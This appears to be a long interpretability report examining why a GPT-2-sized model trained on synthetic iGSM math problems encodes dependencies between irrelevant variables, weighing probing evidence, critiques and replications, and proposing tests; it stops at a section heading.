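# Why language models encode problem variables they do not need, and how to test the explanations

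## What makes a variable irrelevant, and three explanations for finding it in a model

When a language model solves a problem, its internal state often carries information about quantities that the answer does not depend on, and researchers disagree about why. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, without computing E = 8. E is an irrelevant variable because the correct answer does not depend on it. The relation between E and X is irrelevant for the same reason.

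A person who works backwards from Y has no reason to return to E's line. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on longer synthetic problems of the same kind, and its solutions almost always left out the quantities they did not need. Yet even before the model read the question, its internal state encoded which quantities depend on which, including pairs like E and X. Ye and colleagues saw this as a skill beyond what the training data required, and perhaps an early sign of more general intelligence. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, thought it was roughly what text prediction should produce. A third possibility is that the encoded information serves no purpose and is a by-product of how the network computes.

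### Prediction, hidden states, probes and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and the most common kind learns by predicting the next word, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next. This procedure does not reward right answers as such. If the training text consists of problems with worked solutions, each token of the problem statement counts as much in ordinary pretraining as each token of the solution.

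Inside the transformer, each token position holds a vector, and every layer adds an update to it. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and the running sum of the updates is the residual stream. An operation called attention lets each position use hidden states from earlier positions, but never from later ones. The network applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned for one line of a problem will also run on the lines around it.

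To find out what a hidden state carries, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some variable from hidden states. Suppose the probe has to report, for any two variables, whether the first depends on the second. The X, E, Y problem has six ordered pairs and only two real dependencies (E on X, and Y on X), so a classifier that always answered "no" would get four out of six right without using the hidden states. A variable therefore counts as decodable only if a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. The probe may also learn to do the task itself, which would lead researchers to wrongly attribute its computation to the model. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) takes care to avoid this problem in its experiments.

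Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. Interventions test whether the model uses it, by changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another input, and ablation removes a component or a direction. In the example, one could write a second problem in which E = 3 + 2, so that E no longer depends on X, and patch the relevant hidden state from that problem into the first. If the model then answers that E does not depend on X, it was using the encoding. A variable is causally used when changing its encoding changes the output in the way the variable predicts.

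### Four senses of "irrelevant"

Whether information is useful depends on the task. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, describes a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't matter to the rat until it wants to climb out. For a language model, "the task" could mean at least four things, and the example variable E is relevant under some of these meanings and irrelevant under others.

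The simplest kind of relevance is relevance to the answer. Changing E's line to E = 9 + X, or deleting it, leaves Y at 7, so E and its dependence on X are both irrelevant to the answer. This depends on the question, and if the question had been to find E, Y would be the irrelevant variable.

A variable that the answer does not depend on can still be relevant to the written solution. A student might compute every quantity in order and write down E = 8 on the way to Y, and a model trained on that student's solutions would need E to predict them. The solutions in the data of Ye and colleagues contain only necessary steps, so there E is irrelevant to the solution as well. However, a model that reliably leaves E out has to determine that Y does not depend on E. That fact is useful for writing the solution, while the value of E and the dependence of E on X are not, so it helps to specify which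 fact about a variable is meant.

A variable can also be irrelevant to predicting the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, informally call a feature useless for predicting a given token if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute it. A feature can therefore be useless at one position and useful at another. The dependence of E on X is useless while the model writes out the solution for Y, but it may be useful in the problem statement. Ye and colleagues shuffle the lines of their problems, and their definitions are never circular. If E = 3 + X comes before the line that defines X, that line cannot mention E, and a predictor that has recorded the dependence can rule E out when it gets there. This gain disappears in the order given above, where X is defined first.

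The last kind of relevance is relevance to any later token. Since later positions can read earlier hidden states, a model can lower its loss by computing something at one position that is useful only at a later one. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. In the format this report calls question-last, the question comes after the problem text, so at the end of E's line the model can't yet know what the question will be. If it asks for E, the solution will have to compute X first and E second. Recording E's dependence on X is therefore useful on average, even if the question turns out to be about Y. In the question-first format, the question precedes the problem text, so the model has already read the request for Y when it reaches E's line, and the solution will not need E. The dependence could still be useful for predicting a later line of the problem text because of the no-circles rule.

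A variable can be useful on average but unneeded in most individual cases. In an artificial task that Wu and colleagues built, each position receives a number, and each of the next ten positions may need the sine of a multiple of that number. In the sparsest version, each of them needs it with probability 0.01, so the chance that none of them needs it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. The model still learned to compute the sine in advance. How far ahead one has to look for a use also varies with the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), hidden states of models trained on text from a formal grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while in path-finding problems they carried a comparatively large amount about tokens further away.

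Much of the disagreement between Davis and Ye and colleagues comes from switching between these senses. Ye and colleagues first observe, correctly, that the dependencies are unnecessary for fitting the solutions. They then describe them as a skill beyond what is necessary to fit the pretraining data. But that data also includes the problem statements, and the claim needs a separate argument for those.

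### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the general reasoning explanation, the model encodes the variable because it has learned a reusable skill that it can apply to questions and tasks outside its training. Ye and colleagues favour this explanation. They describe sorting out the relations among things mentioned in a text as a general skill, which further training on instructions might turn into an ability to discover causal relationships or to say what follows when a quantity changes. The conference version, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025), repeats the claim.

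The training-data explanation is that the model encodes the variable because doing so helps predict the training text, even though it does not help answer the question. Within days of the paper, Davis argued that the model was learning only to predict tokens, not to solve problems, and that dependencies between quantities are "probably" relevant to prediction. He did not measure how relevant they are. His objection shows that we can't assume a variable is unneeded for training just because it is unneeded for the solution, but it does not show that prediction produced the encoding.

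The byproduct explanation says that the model encodes the variable although it doesn't help at that point. This can happen in two ways. First, information from the input can remain in the hidden state, which is a transformed version of the text so far, because the network has no particular need to remove what turns out not to matter. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required some linguistic property with models whose task did not, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise found that when a model answered questions about images, probes could read both the details the question concerned and details nobody had asked about from the full residual stream. Second, training builds a computation for positions where it is useful, and the same parameters then carry it out at positions where it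 is not. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

Input traces explain some encodings better than others. The line E = 3 + X contains both variables, so a probe might recover their relation from little more than a trace of that line. If we add a fourth line, Z = E + 1, then Z also depends on X, but no single line contains both Z and X. Either the model or the probe must combine the two lines to relate Z to X.

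The explanations make different predictions for four kinds of test.

| Test | General reasoning | Training data | Byproduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text in which the variable never helps prediction | Encoding remains, if other variables still require the skill | Encoding disappears | Encoding remains, as an input trace or wherever a shared circuit runs |
| A later question about the variable | Correct answer, using the encoding | Correct answer only if the training text rewarded similar ones | No reason to expect use of the encoding |
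| A new task that needs the variable | Faster learning than in a model without the encoding | Advantage only where the task resembles the original prediction problem | No particular advantage |
| An untrained network | Not decodable | Not decodable | Input traces decodable, shared circuits not |

Changing the training text mainly tests the training-data explanation, since the other two both allow the encoding to survive. The change is hard to make properly. The variable has to be useless for predicting the next token and every later one. In the example, the question would have to come first, so that no solution can need E, and E's line would have to carry no information about the other lines. The model must still have to work out the dependencies that Y needs. If no problem required any dependency, the model would have no skill to learn, and the general reasoning explanation would not predict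 an encoding either.

A correct answer to a later question about the variable is weak evidence that the model can use what it encodes, because attention gives the model access to the whole problem statement and it can work out E from scratch once asked. The model also saw questions like "What is E?" in training, since any quantity in the problem might have been the one to compute, whereas "Does E depend on X?" is a new type of question. A correct answer to the new type would favour the general reasoning explanation if the answer also changed, in the predicted direction, when an experimenter changed the encoding.

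Testing the encoding with a new task is difficult because it depends on a comparison between models. Suppose the task is to identify which quantities change if X goes up by one. The right answer includes E, so encoding the dependence of E on X is now useful. If a model with the encoding learns this task from fewer examples than a similar model without it, then the encoding, or something that came along with it, is probably helping. But further training can make use of almost any readable information, including information encoded by accident. Quick learning is therefore decent evidence that an encoding is usable, but much weaker evidence about why it was there.

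The easiest of the four tests is to probe an untrained network. Ye and colleagues did this by comparing their probes with probes on a randomly initialised transformer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why this comparison matters. In many settings, sparse autoencoders, tools that break hidden states down into supposedly readable components, scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. If a probe reads a variable equally well from an untrained network, the input and the probe are together enough to explain the result. If it reads the variable only from the trained network, simple input traces become a poor explanation, but circuit sharing could still explain the result because training also produces the shared circuit.

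### Origin and function

So far this report has used "why" for two questions: what in training produced the encoding (its origin), and whether the finished model can and does use it (its function). The general reasoning explanation, as Ye and colleagues present it, makes a claim about both, which is one reason it is hard to test all at once.

Biologists routinely distinguish a structure's origin from its present function. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, the language model researcher Naomi Saphra compares some structures in trained networks to the human tailbone, which once had a use, and others to junk DNA, a side effect that may never have had one. Saphra also told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures that look important in a language model may be vestigial. A feature could help a half-trained model and then fall out of use as better features develop. Someone who examined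 only the finished model could still decode the feature and might well conclude, wrongly, that the model uses it. Saphra recommends looking at several stages of training, but cautions that causal claims still require interventions.

A later position can also use a feature that the model did not learn for that purpose. Wu and colleagues call such features breadcrumbs, in contrast to pre-caching. A model computes a breadcrumb because it helps with the present token, and the same feature happens to be what a later position needs. An intervention would find a causal effect at the later position, but that position's needs don't explain why the model learned the feature. Rofin and colleagues similarly distinguish a "teleological" view of features, which concerns their role in the finished algorithm, from a developmental view, which concerns the training signal that produced them.

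Function also comes in degrees. Baker and colleagues separate information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information, enough to identify an object, but in a format that needs a lot more processing. The dependence of E on X could be the opposite, easy for a linear probe to read but useless to the model while it solves for Y. To answer the function question, we therefore need to find out whether the model could use the encoding if a task called for it, and whether it does so in the case at hand.

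Once origin and function are distinguished, the three explanations no longer seem mutually exclusive. Suppose training builds a circuit that reads a line such as Y = X + 2, records that Y depends on X, and joins such records into chains, because the solutions require it. The circuit works for any names and numbers, and the same parameters run at every position, so it also runs on E = 3 + X and records that E depends on X. If the question came first and nothing in the rest of the text needs that record, then the record is a byproduct of a general circuit. The training-data explanation can also overlap with the others, since pressure to predict the lines of the problem statement might have built, or helped to build, the same circuit.

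Such a model would keep its record of E and X even when the record had no use in its training text, and an untrained network would not have it. The other two tests could still have either result. Rofin and colleagues note that circuit sharing gives a position access to knowledge learned elsewhere, so later layers might be able to use the record if somebody asked about E. Or they might be able to read it only when writing solutions. A circuit that handles any pair of names is general in a modest sense, but the general reasoning explanation also requires the skill to carry over to questions and tasks that were not in the training.

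## A transformer trained only on synthetic arithmetic problems

We can claim that a model learned something its training did not require only if we know what the training contained. Outsiders don't know what commercial models were trained on, so Ye and colleagues trained their own model from scratch on problems generated by a program. They considered GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths word problems, but its training set has only about 7,500 problems, too few to train a model from scratch. Their generator, iGSM, can produce as many problems as they like. It also records which quantities depend on which in every problem, so they could later check the probes against a known answer.

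### How the generator builds a problem

The program has four ready-made hierarchies. One runs from schools to classrooms to kinds of backpack to stationery, with about 100 items on each level. For each problem, the program picks two to four neighbouring levels, takes a few items from each, and links items on adjacent levels. Ye and colleagues call the result the structure graph. Each link represents a quantity that a sentence can state, such as the number of film studios in Central High. Other quantities are never stated but follow from the hierarchy, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, which is the number of school daypacks plus the number of messenger backpacks. No single problem explains that a daypack is a backpack, so the model has to learn this from many problems.

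Next the program draws the dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. Each stated quantity gets between one and four inputs, one of which may be a random number. The program first builds the part needed for the answer, working backwards from the quantity in the question. It then adds the irrelevant quantities, which may depend on anything already in the graph, including the quantity in the question.

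Ye and colleagues print an easy example, which looks like this with letters in place of the long names:

| Letter | Quantity | Definition | In the text? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | School daypacks per dance studio | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| M | Messenger backpacks per film studio | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Film studios in Central High | D + M | Yes | Yes |
| S | School daypacks per film studio | 12 + M + C | Yes | Yes |
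| P | Backpacks per film studio | S + M | No | Yes |
| T | Backpacks in Central High (the question) | C × P | No | Yes |
| F | Film studios in Riverview High | 5 × (P + D) | Yes | No |
| R | Dance studios in Riverview High | P + M + S + T | Yes | No |

The program writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles the sentences. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, so 17 + 13 = 7. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from bad reasoning than from bad arithmetic.

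The solution computes D = 17, M = 13, C = 7, S = 9, P = 22 and T = 16, with each quantity after its inputs. F and R do not appear. Ye and colleagues measure difficulty by counting operations. A quantity with t inputs takes t − 1 operations, with a minimum of one. S has three inputs (12, M and C), so it takes two operations, and the whole solution takes seven.

### The model and how well it does

The model has the design of the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but with a newer way of encoding word positions. It has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. Ye and colleagues trained one version on "medium" problems, with at most 20 stated quantities and 15 operations, and another on "hard" problems, with at most 28 quantities and 21 operations. The medium version trained for 100,000 steps, each on 512 stretches of text containing problems and solutions one after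 another.

A model could do well on such data by memorising types of solution. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues reduced every solution to a template, which kept the pattern of steps but not the numbers or names. They used a hash function to sort the templates into 23 groups, 17 for training and six for testing, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem. They estimate that problems with 15 operations alone have at least 7 billion templates.

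A program checked every step of the model's solutions as well as the final number. When the question came last, the model solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations. It had never seen a longer solution in training, but it still solved 91.8% of problems with 20 operations and 76.8% of those with 23. Ye and colleagues add in the conference version that the test problems were about as long in tokens as the training problems, so the added length was in the reasoning.

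*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found a steeper decline. It followed the recipe for the medium data and applied the same strict check. The main run solved 98.3% of problems with 15 operations, 77.0% with 20 and 39.7% with 23. Doubling the training raised the last figure only to 41.3%. The skill looks reliable within the range of the training data, but how far it extends beyond that range is less certain than it appeared from the original results.

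### Short solutions

On ordinary test problems from the medium data, the trained model's correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unneeded quantities. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has what they call a "level-1" skill, computing only what the question requires, rather than a "level-0" skill, computing everything until the answer turns up. Davis rejects most of the paper but accepts this result and finds it rather interesting.

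It needs some qualification, because all the solutions in the training data were minimal too. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the solutions to 15-operation problems were minimal, and 38% of those problems had no irrelevant stated quantity to leave out. So the model leaves out irrelevant quantities because its training solutions did. But it still has to work out which quantities are irrelevant, and imitating the style of those solutions doesn't explain how it does that.

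The standard test problems also contain few irrelevant quantities that the model could leave out. Problems with 15 operations state 2.7 on average, and those with 23 state 1.4. Puduppully and colleagues therefore built problems with more, typically 6 to 11. With the original question, the model's solutions included an unneeded quantity in at most 1.3% of the problems it answered correctly.

Ye and colleagues also tried re-asking, which keeps the problem text but changes the question to ask for a new quantity chosen at random. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of solutions that included an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In the problems with more irrelevant quantities, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities lay on the chain that led to the original question, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of the unneeded ones available.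 In the backpack example, a model asked for S might also compute P and T but would rarely compute F.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimal solutions cannot be distinguished from a habit of computing towards the end of the chain. They are right about the standard test, where the question always concerns the end of the chain from which the program built the problem. (They also say that nothing else ever depends on the quantity in the question, but in the backpack example R depends on T.) However, a habit alone does not explain their re-asking results. Over 90% of the correctly answered re-asked problems still had minimal solutions, so the question must usually be guiding what the model computes.

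### Six things to look for inside the model

To find out how the model does this, Ye and colleagues defined six properties and trained a probe for each. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the small problem from the previous section (X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2), with a question about Y. The entries for the last four properties describe the point at which the model has just written "X = 5".

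| Property | Meaning | In the X, E, Y problem |
|---|---|---|
| dep(A, B) | A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | True for (E, X) and (Y, X), false for the other four pairs |
| nece(A) | The answer requires A | True for X and Y, false for E |
| known(A) | The solution has already computed A | True for X, false for E and Y |
| value(A) | The value of A, or a code for "not computed yet" | 5 for X, the code for E and Y |
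| can_next(A) | All inputs of A are ready, so the next sentence could compute it | True for E and Y |
| nece_next(A) | can_next(A) and nece(A) are both true | True for Y, false for E |

The shortest solution requires nece and nece_next in some form, but not dep(E, X) or can_next(E). If probes can also read dep(E, X) and can_next(E), the model encodes more than its solutions require.

### V-probing step by step

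An ordinary probe tests a hidden state for one fixed property, such as whether a word is a noun. The property dep concerns a pair of quantities, and Ye and colleagues estimate that there are around 100,000 possible names for a quantity. Their method, V-probing (V for variable), therefore gives the names of the two quantities to the network as extra text.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its parameters no longer change.
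2. Cut off the text at the point of interest. For dep in the question-last format, this is the end of the problem statement, just before the question. For nece it is just after the question, and for the other four properties it is the start of the solution or the end of a solution sentence.
3. Append a start marker, the names of A and B with a separator between them, and an end marker. Properties of a single quantity need only one name.
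4. Run the network on the extended text, with a small trainable change to the embedding layer, which turns each token into its initial vector.
5. Take the last layer's hidden state at the end marker and pass it to a linear classifier, which outputs the value of the property.

Training adjusts only the classifier and the change to the embedding layer. That change has rank 8, so it is the product of two matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embedding size of 768, the change has 8 × (50,257 + 768), or about 408,000, adjustable numbers. The frozen network has 124 million parameters.

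The probe is small but heavily trained. On the medium data, Ye and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 25.6 million examples. They trained the network itself for the same number of steps at twice the batch size. With this much training, even a small probe might learn part of the task, so they also ran the procedure on a randomly initialised transformer.

### The dependencies of irrelevant quantities

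The important case is dep(A, B) where A is irrelevant to the question. Ye and colleagues report these scores separately for pairs with a dependency and pairs without one. The table gives the range of scores for the medium data, from ordinary problems to problems with 23 operations.

| Format | Correct when A depends on B | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last | 99.2–99.6% | 99.3–99.6% |
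| Question-first | 97.8–98.8% | 99.0–99.4% |

The split matters because most pairs have no dependency. A classifier that always answered "false" would be right 83% of the time overall but score zero in the first column of percentages. Scores on the hard data were about the same, between 98.8% and 99.6%. Ye and colleagues report that for all six properties the trained network beat both the majority guess and the random network, except on the hardest problems. They break down the scores by label only for trained networks, so it is not clear how well a random network does on the pairs that matter most here.

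The probe probably does more than notice that two names occur in the same sentence. In the backpack example, the irrelevant quantities F and R together have 11 dependencies, and for five of these, no sentence names both the quantity and the one it depends on. For instance, F depends on C because F uses P, P includes S, and S uses C. The text doesn't state that P includes S, which follows from the fact that a daypack is a backpack. Ye and colleagues do not break down the dep scores by the number of links, but if such chains are anywhere near this common in general, a probe that failed on them could not score 98% or 99%.

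Accuracy was also nearly the same for irrelevant quantities as for all quantities together. In the question-last format this isn't surprising. The network hasn't read the question yet, so it has no firm way to tell which quantities will turn out to be irrelevant. The question-first result is more informative, because there the network has the question before it reads the problem, and the probe still recovers the dependencies of quantities that the question has made irrelevant. (The order of question and problem also affects whether the dependencies could help to predict the text, which is the subject of the next section.)

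Ye and colleagues call this a "level-2" skill. They argue that people usually start from the question and work backwards, whereas the model works out all the dependencies before it has a question. In their slides for the paper, they write that the model computes "all-pair dependencies" and humans don't. They believe this may be the first result of its kind, and they base their suggestion about general intelligence on it.

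They caution that the findings may not apply directly to models like GPT-4 or to harder mathematics. They suggest that further training on instructions could make the skill useful for other tasks, but they did not carry out that training. They also tested no human subjects, so their comparison with people relies on a book about the psychology of reasoning.

### Does the probe ask the question?

The probing method creates a problem for the claim that the model computes the dependencies "before any question is asked". This is an inference from the published description of V-probing, and no experiment has confirmed it. Neither of the paper's critics discussed here raises the problem. Davis says he did not examine the probing method, and Puduppully and colleagues study written solutions, not hidden states.

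In the X, E, Y problem, the experimenter appends the names "E" and "X" after the network has processed the three lines. All 12 layers run at these new positions too, and attention gives them access to every line of the problem. By the end marker, the network could have found that E's line mentions X and stored the result in the hidden state that the classifier reads. Appending the names and training a classifier on the result therefore amounts to asking the network whether one variable depends on the other. The probe could give the right answer even if the network had worked out nothing about E and X before the names were appended.

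The comparison with a random network makes it unlikely that the classifier and the embedding change alone explain the trained network's results. It does not show whether the trained network stores dependencies in advance or works them out on demand, because a random network has learned to do neither and should do badly in both cases.

It is quite plausible that the network works out these dependencies on demand, because training teaches it something very similar. In the question-last format, the network must work out what the quantity in the question depends on before it can write the first sentence of a minimal solution. After a question about A, nece(B) means almost the same thing as dep(A, B), so the probe's training might only have to make the start marker and the first name work like a question about A.

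Some evidence suggests that the network traces dependencies this way once it has a question. Ye and colleagues probed nece layer by layer in models of different depths, including one with 20 layers. Probes on early layers were already accurate for quantities close to the question, but only probes on deeper layers were accurate for quantities up to eight links away. We would expect this pattern if the network works backwards from the question, a little further in each layer.

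The network can also do a fair amount of this work without writing out any steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model of the same size to give the answer immediately. It was right on 98% of problems with five operations and 94% of those with seven. The model could have done part of the work while reading the problem, so the result doesn't show when the computation happened. It does show that a 12-layer model can readily resolve several links in a row.

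The embedding change, as described, applies to the whole embedding layer, so it can alter the vectors for the words of the problem as well as those for the appended names. The probe then uses hidden states that differ slightly from those the model produces in normal use. In principle, training the probe could even push the network to prepare dependencies earlier than it normally would.

If the network holds nothing about E and X until somebody names them, only part of the level-2 claim would survive. The trained weights would still contain a procedure that works for irrelevant quantities as well as needed ones, which would still be an interesting result. But the claims about timing and about all pairs would not hold. The backpack problem has eight quantities and therefore 56 ordered pairs, and the network has to work out just one of them to answer the probe. The question this report started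 from would also change, because there would be no encoding of an irrelevant dependency to explain. We would instead need to explain why the lookup procedure is so general, which is less mysterious, since any quantity might have been the one in the question.

None of this shows that the network does work on demand. High scores on V-probing fit both accounts.

### A probe that does not append names

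A better test would keep the names away from the network. The experimenter would run the unmodified network on only the problem statement, save the hidden states, and give the probe only those states. In a simple version, the probe is a small classifier that takes two hidden states, one from the sentence that defines A and one from the sentence that defines B.

This version would miss some dependencies even if the network stores them. If the sentence about F comes before the sentence about S, the network can't encode at F's sentence that F depends on C, because attention covers only earlier text, so it could record the dependency only at a later position. The probe should therefore be able to search the saved states up to the end of the problem, for example with a single attention step of its own that uses the names of A and B to select positions.

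With only one such step, the probe could retrieve a stored record that F depends on C, but it would have great difficulty following the chain from F through P and S by itself. Its accuracy should therefore be compared on short and long chains. If it detects three-link dependencies nearly as well as one-link dependencies, the network has very probably worked out the long chains while reading. If accuracy drops sharply after one link, the network may be storing little more than the individual sentences. This second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because the network might store long chains in a form that such a simple probe cannot detect.

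In a similar experiment, *H-Probes* (2026) trains probes to read from hidden states how deep an item lies in a graph and how far apart two items are. One of its tests uses step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. A second language model judged which steps depended on which, and the test pooled the hidden states for all the tokens in a step into one representation. The judge's graphs are noisy, and the probes read steps of a solution rather than quantities in a problem with no question yet. The basic idea would still carry over to iGSM, where the generator supplies exact graphs. Puduppully and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so the experiment would not require training a new model.

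### Errors in the output

For one of the six properties, there is evidence that what the probe detects is related to the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues studied re-asked problems because the model writes hardly any unneeded steps on ordinary ones. They collected the unneeded quantities that appeared in otherwise correct solutions and checked what the nece probe had predicted about them before the solution began.

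There were 332 such quantities in question-last problems generated with 15 operations. The probe correctly classified only 105 (32%) as unneeded. It classified the other 227 as needed, and the model then computed them. Over all quantities in the same kind of problem, the probe was right 93.4% of the time, so its errors are heavily concentrated where the model's solution also goes wrong. On longer question-last problems from the medium data, the probe was right on about 36% to 49% of these quantities. In the question-first format it was right on about 22% to 24%, and on the hard data 17% to 25%.

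The 93.4% figure mixes needed and unneeded quantities. A better comparison would be how often the probe was right about unneeded quantities that the model left out. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody changed the encoding to see whether the solution changed. The objection about appended names applies to nece as well. The same tracing procedure may go wrong both when the probe supplies the name and when the model writes its solution. Even then, the probe would be picking up a computation that matters for the output.

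The scores may also indicate when the network works out dependencies. When Ye and colleagues re-asked 15-operation problems, accuracy on nece fell from 99.8% to 93.4% in the question-last format, but only from 99.9% to 98.5% in the question-first format. One explanation is that a network that reads the problem first predicts something about the question, then doesn't fully correct that prediction. This would fit Puduppully and colleagues' finding that unneeded steps tend to follow the chain to the original question. If this explanation is right, the network works out some dependencies before it reads the question. But these would be dependencies on the chain it predicts it will need, so they would be little evidence about pairs like E and X.

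Ye and colleagues ran a similar analysis on wrong solutions, looking at the first quantity that the model tried to compute too early. They attribute these mistakes mainly to errors in can_next or nece_next. There is some support for this in the nece_next results: on problems with 20 operations and the question last, the probe correctly reported "false" for only 119 of 228 such quantities, or about half. The can_next probe was correct for 172 of 227, so in three quarters of these cases the model made the mistake even though the probe's output was correct.

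No comparable evidence exists for the dependencies of irrelevant quantities. If the network gets dep(E, X) wrong while solving for Y, the error does not appear in the solution, because a correct solution for Y never mentions E. Asking the network about E instead does not solve this problem, because the new question makes E relevant.

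## Whether the unneeded dependencies help to predict the training text

In his review, dated 3 August 2024, Davis objected that training had rewarded the model for predicting the next token, not for solving problems. He found it "not at all surprising" that information about which quantities depend on which would help with next-token prediction.

His own argument for this is thin. He points out that transformers learn associations between words, and calls the dependency result a weak version of the same thing. But those associations, like the one between daypacks and backpacks, hold across many texts. iGSM, the problem generator, draws new dependencies for every problem, so F may depend on C in one problem and C on F in the next. To find out whether dependencies help prediction, we have to look at how the generator produces its text.

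### Davis's complaint about the data

Most of Davis's review makes other objections. He calls the problems gibberish. One sentence sets the number of ice creams in a market to 13 more than the difference between the number of markets in a district and the number of grapes in a cheese. Every sentence follows the same template, and the arithmetic is modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies between them. The seven billion solution templates amount to only four or five choices per operation over 15 operations (Davis gives 3.9). He concludes that a transformer trained on such text isn't a language model at all, and that the experiments have almost nothing to do with how large language models handle word problems.

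Davis expects the reply that he has missed the point because the experiments were meant to be idealised. He asks why, in that case, anyone would present equations as word problems. He writes that the paper would not have provoked his long critique if its title had been about arithmetic constraints modulo 23.

The complaint is a good reason not to extend the results to commercial models, but it is barely relevant to why this particular transformer encodes dependencies that its solutions don't need. Davis concedes that if this system can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. The modulus is irrelevant here because whether F depends on C has nothing to do with their values. The uniform sentences even strengthen his objection about prediction. Once the model has learned the template, words like "The number of each" add almost nothing to the loss, so most of the remaining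 loss in a problem statement comes from names, numbers and operations.

In the conference version, Ye and colleagues repeat the claim without citing Davis or answering him. They do say in a new footnote that their conclusions would still hold with 2003 in place of 23. They also concede that iGSM may be very different from real pretraining data, and reply that future models will probably rely on synthetic maths problems. But that passage was already in the July 2024 version, so it isn't a response to the review.

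### What a dependency is worth to a predictor

The calculation in this part is an inference from the published generator. Neither Davis nor Ye and colleagues make it.

Dependencies in iGSM are never circular. Suppose the lines E = 3 + X and X = W + 2 both come before the line that defines W. E and X both depend on W, so neither can appear in that line. Suppose also that ten names would otherwise be equally likely to come next in the line, and that four of them depend on W. A predictor with no record of the dependencies gives each name a probability of 1/10, while one with a full record gives each of the six remaining names 1/6. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the record lowers the loss by log₂(10/6), or about 0.74 bits.

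Part of that saving doesn't require chains. If the line for one of the four excluded quantities mentions W, as the line for X does, a predictor that stores only single lines can exclude that quantity and save log₂(10/9), about 0.15 bits. The other 0.59 bits come from excluding quantities like E, which depend on W only indirectly.

The backpack problem from the previous section shows that the dependencies of irrelevant quantities can matter too. In the order Ye and colleagues print, the text begins with F = 5 × (P + D) and S = 12 + M + C, and C's line comes third. By then, S, P, F and T all depend on C, so the only other quantities C's line can contain are D, M and R, and it contains D and M. Although the answer doesn't require F, a predictor that missed F's dependence on C would be choosing among four names instead of three. If the names are equally likely, this adds log₂(4/3), or about 0.42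 bits, to its loss.

When the generator adds an irrelevant quantity, half of the time it draws the inputs only from a separate group of irrelevant quantities that have no connection to the main graph. This provides another clue for prediction, because if a line names one member of the group, the other names in the line are more likely to be members too. To use this clue, a predictor has to keep track of which quantities belong to the group, and membership is a fact about the dependencies of irrelevant quantities.

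Davis is right that dependencies help, because the best possible predictor of the problem text would have to use them, including the ones the answer doesn't need. If "fitting the data" means predicting all of it as well as possible, Ye and colleagues are wrong to say that the skill goes beyond what fitting requires.

It is less clear that the gain is large enough to explain the encoding. The names aren't equally likely, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. The gain also depends on the order of the lines. If every link in a chain has its own line, there is a gain only when all of those lines come before the line they constrain. In a random order, the chance of this is 1/2 for one link, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. Most of the loss on the rest of the text can't be reduced. Each random number adds log₂(23), about 4.5 bits, however good the predictor is.

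One could measure this without training a new model, by stopping the text after "The number of each Central High's Film Studio equals" and looking at the probabilities the trained model gives to the possible names. If it gives almost no probability to F, which it can exclude only by following a chain, it uses chains to predict the text. If it excludes only S, whose line mentions C directly, predicting the problem text is a poor explanation for an encoding of longer chains. A positive result would show what the finished model does but only suggest why training produced the encoding.

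### Whether training counted the problem text

This argument assumes that the training loss covers the problem statement as well as the solution. Ye and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but their description of the training doesn't mention leaving any tokens out of the loss.

A follow-up paper gives a stronger hint. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the solutions, then compared "standard auto-regressive pretraining" with a version that ignored the loss on the wrong names. They would presumably have mentioned it if the standard version already ignored the loss on the problem statements, so the loss very probably covers the whole text.

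The follow-up also shows how a change in the data can make an irrelevant quantity relevant to prediction. Before each correct step, the generator could insert the name of a quantity that the solution wasn't yet ready to compute, followed by a special token for going back. It picked these names at random, and some were irrelevant to the answer. In the printed example, the solution twice begins to define R and goes back. To predict the special token after R's name, the model has to work out that R's inputs are not ready. If a probe found that a model trained on this data tracked R's inputs, general intelligence would not be needed to explain it.

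### Putting the question first

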